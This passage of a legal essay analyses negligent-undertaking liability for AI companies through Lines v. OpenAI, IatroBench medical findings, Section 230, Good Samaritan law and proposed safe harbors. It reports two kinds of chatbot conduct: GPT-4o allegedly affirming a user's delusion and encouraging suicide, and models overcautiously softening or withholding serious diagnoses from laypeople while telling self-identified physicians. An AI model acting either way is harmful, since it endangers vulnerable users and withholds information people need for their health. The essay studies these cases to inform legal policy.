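In July 2026, Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI and Altman in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a Tech Justice Law case. He alleges that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, affirmed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He survived the attempt. The seventh and last claim, negligent undertaking, is against only Altman.

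According to the complaint, OpenAI owed its customers a duty to make its products safe and had set up teams to carry it out. Altman was not supposed to do this work himself, but he allegedly took charge of it in 2024 so that OpenAI could launch GPT-4o a day before a competitor's model. He then allegedly ordered the teams to finish within days what normally took months. The complaint argues that he increased the risk to customers and took over a duty that OpenAI owed them, which are two of the three alternative conditions for liability in §324A.

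If these allegations are true, Lines has a much better answer to the baseline question than the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. OpenAI's teams would have continued their testing if Altman had not intervened, so Lines can argue that his intervention left customers worse off. If the court accepts that Altman took over OpenAI's duty, Lines will not need to prove reliance or increased risk.

Altman can reply that a chief executive who sets a launch date is running the company, not volunteering a service to it, and that he hurried the safety teams but did not replace them. Causation may be harder still for Lines. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and his crisis came in March 2025. The complaint itself says that OpenAI updated the model in between and that his conversations changed around the same time. He would have to show that longer testing before the launch would have prevented the behavior that harmed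 him.

Lines is already suing the company for negligence and defective design, so the claim may matter mainly because it could make Altman personally liable. The complaint refers to "Sam's death", although Lines survived, which suggests that his lawyers adapted the claim from another case.

### Chatbots that soften medical answers

The undertaking claim in *Lines* concerns the model's testing, not the help ChatGPT offered in conversation. Gringras applies the doctrine to the conversation. In his example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, poor peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot mentions eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot raises the possibility of a pituitary tumor and recommends an urgent scan.

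Gringras tested for this difference in IatroBench, a preregistered study of six leading AI models. He reports that the models withheld critical information from laypeople but gave it to users who identified themselves as physicians or asked questions as a physician would. He attributes the difference to training and instructions that make models soften blunt medical answers or refuse to give them. His legal article does not report how often the models withheld information or how large the difference was.

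Gringras argues that this practice breaches §323. AI companies did not have to answer health questions, but they chose to, and OpenAI says that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT such questions. A reassuring answer can relieve the worry that would have sent the woman to a doctor. He compares the chatbot to the infirmary in *Zelenko*, and users' trust in it to the mother's trust in the crossing guard.

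He compares a reassuring answer with no answer, so his argument could succeed even under the stricter baseline. But IatroBench does not measure that comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 people with a dangerous symptom would see a doctor if they had no chatbot, 50 would after a softened answer, and 90 would after a full answer. IatroBench shows that companies could give the fuller answer, which helps to prove carelessness. To prove increased risk, a plaintiff needs evidence that the softened answer reduced the number from 60 to 50. If it instead raised the number to 65, because it told people to see a doctor if symptoms continued, the company would have reduced the overall risk despite giving a poor answer.

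An individual could still sue if she canceled an appointment because the chatbot reassured her. A Florida pastor suing OpenAI makes a related allegation that ChatGPT's bad medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Gringras points out that such plaintiffs would have unusually good evidence. Patients and doctors often disagree about what the doctor said, but a chatbot conversation leaves an exact transcript. If the company had kept the same version of the model, a court could also ask it the same question while posing as a physician and compare the answers.

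He dismisses the usual disclaimer that answers are "for informational purposes only", comparing it to a sign that denies responsibility next to a crossing guard in full uniform. But a warning can sometimes satisfy the duty of reasonable care. A clear statement that the chatbot may leave out serious possibilities would help a company more than a general disclaimer buried in its terms of service.

Gringras calls the wider problem "defensive AI". Companies fear lawsuits over wrong medical answers, so they train their models to say less. The models then leave out serious diagnoses, which exposes the companies to a different kind of lawsuit. He thinks these omissions are harder to defend than random errors because they result from deliberate training. A company could respond that it had a good reason to treat a physician and a layperson differently, since the physician can examine the patient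 and judge which possibilities are realistic. Gringras proposes giving laypeople the full information with suitable context, an explanation of the uncertainty and, where appropriate, advice to see a doctor.

He also considers the objection that his theory would make every search engine, encyclopedia and library liable for the medical facts it leaves out. He replies that the undertakings differ in scope. A search engine that returns links has not assessed anyone's symptoms, while a chatbot that writes three paragraphs about "your" symptoms has. The distinction is reasonable but will not settle every case. A company could describe its service as general health information, a limited undertaking like that of the pump manufacturer in *Byers*, which had only taught workers to use its pumps. Search engines also now write their own answers.

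### Section 230 and the company's own words

Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. This is why people usually cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post.

The Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to a negligent undertaking claim in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo executive told her that she would personally take the complaint to the department responsible, which would deal with it. The profiles stayed up for about two more months, and Barnes sued.

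The court held that Section 230 barred the undertaking claim. Removing a profile is a publisher's job, so a claim that Yahoo did it carelessly treated Yahoo as the publisher of the boyfriend's material. The court let Barnes pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on, because that obligation came from the promise, not from Yahoo's role as a publisher. Few people harmed by AI could bring this second kind of claim, since Barnes's rested on a specific promise made to her in a direct conversation.

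A chatbot's medical answers differ from the Yahoo profiles because the company's own model writes the answers. Gringras argues that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover such text, because no third party provided it. He notes that Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said the same, and that Character.AI did not raise Section 230 as a defense in *Garcia*. A company would have a stronger Section 230 defense if its model had only reproduced someone else's words.

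In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the shooter wrote the messages that OpenAI flagged, so the company could argue that someone else provided the information. But the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not call the police, not that it published her messages or failed to delete them. It could have called the police without publishing or removing anything. *Barnes* is therefore a weaker defense here than it would be for a company that promised to take down a harmful post and did not.

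## The objection that liability discourages volunteering

### The argument and a small model

The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of mishandling an account it had reviewed, an accusation they could not make against a company that never reviewed accounts. William Prosser, a leading tort scholar, saw the same problem in rescue cases. He wrote that the Good Samaritan may have to pay damages, while those who pass by "go on their cheerful way rejoicing". Waisman (2013) quotes him in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, a study of the laws that American states passed to protect rescuers.

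Applied to AI companies, the argument is that a plaintiff can bring a negligent undertaking claim only against a company that has volunteered protection, so companies can avoid the claim by promising less, promising vaguely, or not looking for dangers they would then have to deal with. If many of them do so, the public loses protection it was getting for free. The loss could be large, because a company counts only its own gains and may drop a test that would spare strangers $100 million of harm if the test costs more than it earns the company.

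A company will volunteer if its own benefit exceeds the cost of the service plus its expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay damages multiplied by the amount. Suppose a monitoring program brings a company $10 million in reputation and sales. A careful program costs $6 million and a careless one $2 million, and customers cannot tell them apart. A vague promise to take safety seriously costs $1 million and brings in $3 million. The chance that an injured person sues is 20% if the program is careful and 50% if it is careless, and damages are $50 million. Courts find the careless program careless in 80% of suits. The table shows results for different rates at which courts wrongly find the careful program careless.

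| Company's net gain in $ millions (invented numbers) | No liability | Courts wrong in 10% of suits against careful companies | Courts wrong in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful program | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Careless program | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Vague promise | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without liability, the company chooses the careless program because it is the cheapest way to earn the $10 million. If courts are fairly accurate, the careful program is the most profitable, and its expected liability is only $1 million. If courts wrongly hold liable half of the careful companies that come before them, the expected liability rises to $5 million and the company makes the vague promise instead. It would switch once this error rate passed 20%, or 10% if each suit also cost $5 million to defend.

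Liability therefore deters a careful company mainly through mistaken verdicts and legal fees. Mistaken verdicts are a real possibility in AI cases. Fathom, an organization that supports private oversight of AI companies, sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. The risk varies with the claim, since a jury can easily tell whether a lab skipped a test it had promised to run but would find it much harder to judge whether a reviewer should have seen an immediate threat eight months before a shooting.

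### Good Samaritan laws

California passed the first law protecting rescuers in 1959. A legislator cited a story about several doctors who had failed to help an injured skier. By 1980 every state had such a law. A typical one protects people who give emergency care in good faith and without pay, unless they are grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. Waisman notes that commentators found no reported case before 1959 in which a doctor had lost a suit over free emergency care. But the prospect of being sued may deter doctors even if they would win.

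Good Samaritan laws seem to have changed doctors' attitudes very little. In 1963, the American Medical Association asked doctors whether fear of a claim made them unwilling to help a stranger in an emergency. In states with such a law, 50.0% said yes, compared with 50.5% in states without one. The share was highest, at 52.5%, in states where legislatures had considered a law and rejected it. Waisman suggests that the debate over these laws may have spread the fear of claims.

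Horwitz and Mead's *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (2009) studied a different group, people who volunteer for charities and public bodies, using surveys of about 19,000 people taken between 1988 and 2001. Where the law gave volunteers some immunity, 57% of respondents had volunteered in the past year, compared with 48% elsewhere. The gap remained at eight or nine percentage points after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for survey year or for lasting differences between states. When Congress extended immunity to the remaining states in 1997, volunteering did not rise significantly more there than in states that already had it.

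Horwitz and Mead still read their results as preliminary evidence that liability deters volunteers. If they are right, it does so despite very few lawsuits. They found only seven written decisions between 1978 and 2006 that involved a straightforward negligence claim against a volunteer.

Companies may respond to liability more strongly than individuals do, because many people do not know the law, while an AI company has lawyers to explain the risk and any protection. *A 5-year change of knowledge and willingness by sampled respondents*, a Korean study of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), reports that Korea's Good Samaritan law is not well known. Physicians, who also follow liability closely, do seem to respond to it. Courtemanche, an economist, reviewed studies of malpractice reform and found that most of the evidence links caps on damages for pain and suffering to a larger supply of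 physicians, without worse results for patients. But these caps only limit what a careless doctor pays and leave the duty of care in place.

### Insurers that inspected workplaces

Insurers are a closer precedent for AI evaluators, because they are businesses that check other companies' safety. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court considered the fall of a hoist carrying 19 men at a Florida building site. The contractor's insurer had inspected the site, although its policy permitted inspections but did not require them. Eighteen plaintiffs won about $1.57 million from the insurer. The court held that they did not have to prove reliance, because they complained of bad inspections rather than missing ones.

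*What Price Liability for Insurance Carriers Who Undertake Voluntary Safety Inspections?* (Boynton and Evans, 1968), written by two lawyers, attacks the decision. It quotes a dissenting judge's prediction that no insurer would dare to inspect again, and a similar warning from a federal judge in Washington in 1966. Both are forecasts and don't show that any insurer canceled inspections. But in October 1965 an industry official said that, because of recent court decisions, insurers had reworded their policies to state that an inspection was not an "undertaking" to determine that anything was safe. This is good evidence for one part of the objection, that liability leads companies to hedge their promises, since the industry itself gave liability as the reason.

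Legislatures also limited liability. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Exemption from Civil Liability for Furnishing Safety Inspection or Advisory Services* (1965) protects insurers from liability for inspecting badly or failing to inspect. It makes exceptions where the insurer's own active negligence created the hazard and where a written service contract required the inspection. A similar law for AI would therefore not protect an evaluator that a lab had hired under such a contract. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 16A* has only the first exception.

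This immunity prevents injured people from recovering damages from those it protects. WorkCompWriter's *Illinois* (2012) describes a worker who fell through a floor opening and became paraplegic. She argued that safety inspectors had failed to notice that a federally required guardrail was missing. An Illinois appeals court held that the inspectors shared her employer's immunity. That immunity is part of a bargain in which injured workers receive workers' compensation without having to prove fault. No comparable scheme exists for people injured by criminals using AI models.

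### Prodigy and Section 230

*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, decided by a New York trial court in 1995, is the best-known case of a company increasing its liability by trying to help. An anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy set rules for posts, screened them with software and appointed people to enforce the rules. The court decided that this control made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for a libelous post as a newspaper is for a libelous article. CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried, had won a similar case in 1991.

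Congress responded within a year by passing Section 230. Besides the protection for publishers that Yahoo used in *Barnes*, the law's subsection (c)(2) protects services that in good faith restrict access to material they consider objectionable. An online service could now remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Congress acted so quickly that the episode provides little evidence of how many services would otherwise have stopped moderating.

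The rule in *Stratton Oakmont* was also much harsher than negligent undertaking. By moderating some posts, Prodigy became responsible for all of them, including those nobody had checked. Under an equivalent rule, a lab that tested its models for cyberattacks would become liable for biological attacks too. The undertaking doctrine limits the lab's duty to the tests it took on. Section 230(c)(2) also would not be an obvious defense to the Tumbler Ridge suits, which are not about OpenAI restricting the shooter's material.

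### Why AI companies have changed their promises

The reasons AI companies have given for weakening some promises have little to do with lawsuits. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. That April, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

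Neither change separates the effect of liability from that of other causes. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason not to say so, and an exception for competition also makes a promise harder to enforce in court. But fear of this particular claim probably doesn't explain the changes, since both were made about a year or more before the Tumbler Ridge families pleaded it against OpenAI. Better evidence would come from comparing companies with the same competitors but different legal risks, or from a company that explained its rewording as openly as the insurers did in 1965.

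### Where the argument is weakest

AI companies cannot avoid liability simply by not volunteering. A developer that creates a danger by releasing a model may owe reasonable care whether or not it promised anything, and deciding not to look for problems could be careless. Failing to act can create legal risk in other fields too. The American Heart Association's *Worried about legal risk of doing CPR?* (2019) reports on a preliminary review of 30 years of lawsuits, in which withholding CPR carried more legal risk than giving it.

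Any chilling effect from liability is likely to be worse among outside evaluators than among the labs that hire them. An evaluator that declines to test a model has created no danger and owes nobody a duty of care. If it agrees to test the model, it takes on a risk of being sued that it could have avoided.

Large developers also have less freedom to stay silent than the objection implies, because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring them to publish safety frameworks. They can still fill those frameworks with modest or vague promises. A narrower promise can be useful, however. If an evaluator states that it tested only for malicious software, it protects itself from lawsuits, and a hospital or power company knows to check for other dangers itself. A vague assurance is worse for the public because people may rely on it without knowing what it covers.

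The effect on public safety depends on which services liability discourages. Courts usually measure added risk against having no service at all, so a monitor whose imperfect work is better than none is not liable unless someone relied on it or it took over another's duty. The rule therefore mainly discourages careless services that lead people to drop other precautions, which are the services most likely to do more harm than good.

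This protection has gaps. A court that follows *Hamil* may compare what the monitor did with what a careful monitor would have done. The Third Restatement also has a stricter rule for a rescuer who takes charge of a helpless person. In its example, a driver taking a badly injured pedestrian to the hospital stops at a tavern, and is liable for harm from the delay even if the pedestrian would have arrived no sooner without him. Waisman found no case in which a court had held a rescuer liable for carelessness that left the victim no worse off. A plaintiff might try to extend the rule to a chatbot talking to a suicidal user, but would have to persuade the court that a conversation amounts to taking charge of someone.

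### Safe harbors and smaller remedies

Legislators could give AI companies the same immunity as insurers. That would remove the fear of mistaken verdicts, but in the model it would also make the careless program the most profitable choice. *Removing Torts* (2025), a framework for deciding when an industry deserves immunity, recommends asking how likely successful lawsuits are and tailoring any protection to interfere as little as possible with accountability, deterrence and compensation. The Maine Legislature's *Insurance inspections* tailors immunity modestly, protecting an insurer only if it tells the customer about the immunity in writing. A customer who has read the notice has less reason to give up its own inspections.

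Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious exchange. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit AI companies once a year. Companies could choose whether to join, and those that earned a certificate would receive a safe harbor from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models. A company would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If an auditing body was too lenient, the commission could cancel its license, and every company it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this threat would keep companies from choosing the least demanding auditor.

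Ball argues that telephone and electricity companies do not pay for crimes their customers commit, and that courts are poorly suited to writing the first standards for AI. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays injured people without a tort suit, and his outline includes no such fund.

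A reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, raised a related objection when Ball suggested that contracts could replace many tort claims. An injured bystander has no contract with the developer. If the bystander cannot sue, they bear the loss even though they were less to blame than the developer and less able to prevent it. The safe harbor has the same effect whenever a certified company is careless but not grossly so. If a lab passed its annual audit and then forgot to run a required test, a person injured by a criminal using the model would probably recover nothing.

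Certification might also reward the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) discusses a California bill offering a liability shield to developers that meet third-party standards. It warns that too much emphasis on procedure could lead to "accountability theatre", with companies producing paperwork instead of real improvements. Ball recognizes that auditors would need to hire people from the industry they oversee, and he suggests limiting the number of these hires and making them sell their shares in AI companies.

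The safe harbor would address only part of the problem. It would apply to claims like those over Tumbler Ridge, where a user committed the violence, but not to claims over softened medical answers, where nobody misused the chatbot. As Ball outlines it, it would also protect developers but not the private bodies that audit them, although outside evaluators have the most reason to decline the work.

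Ball mentions a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. He expects some companies would decline to join under that version. But the presumption addresses mistaken verdicts more directly than full immunity does, and it would still let the injured person sue over the forgotten test. In the invented figures, the company keeps its careful program as long as courts wrongly hold it liable in fewer than one suit in five.
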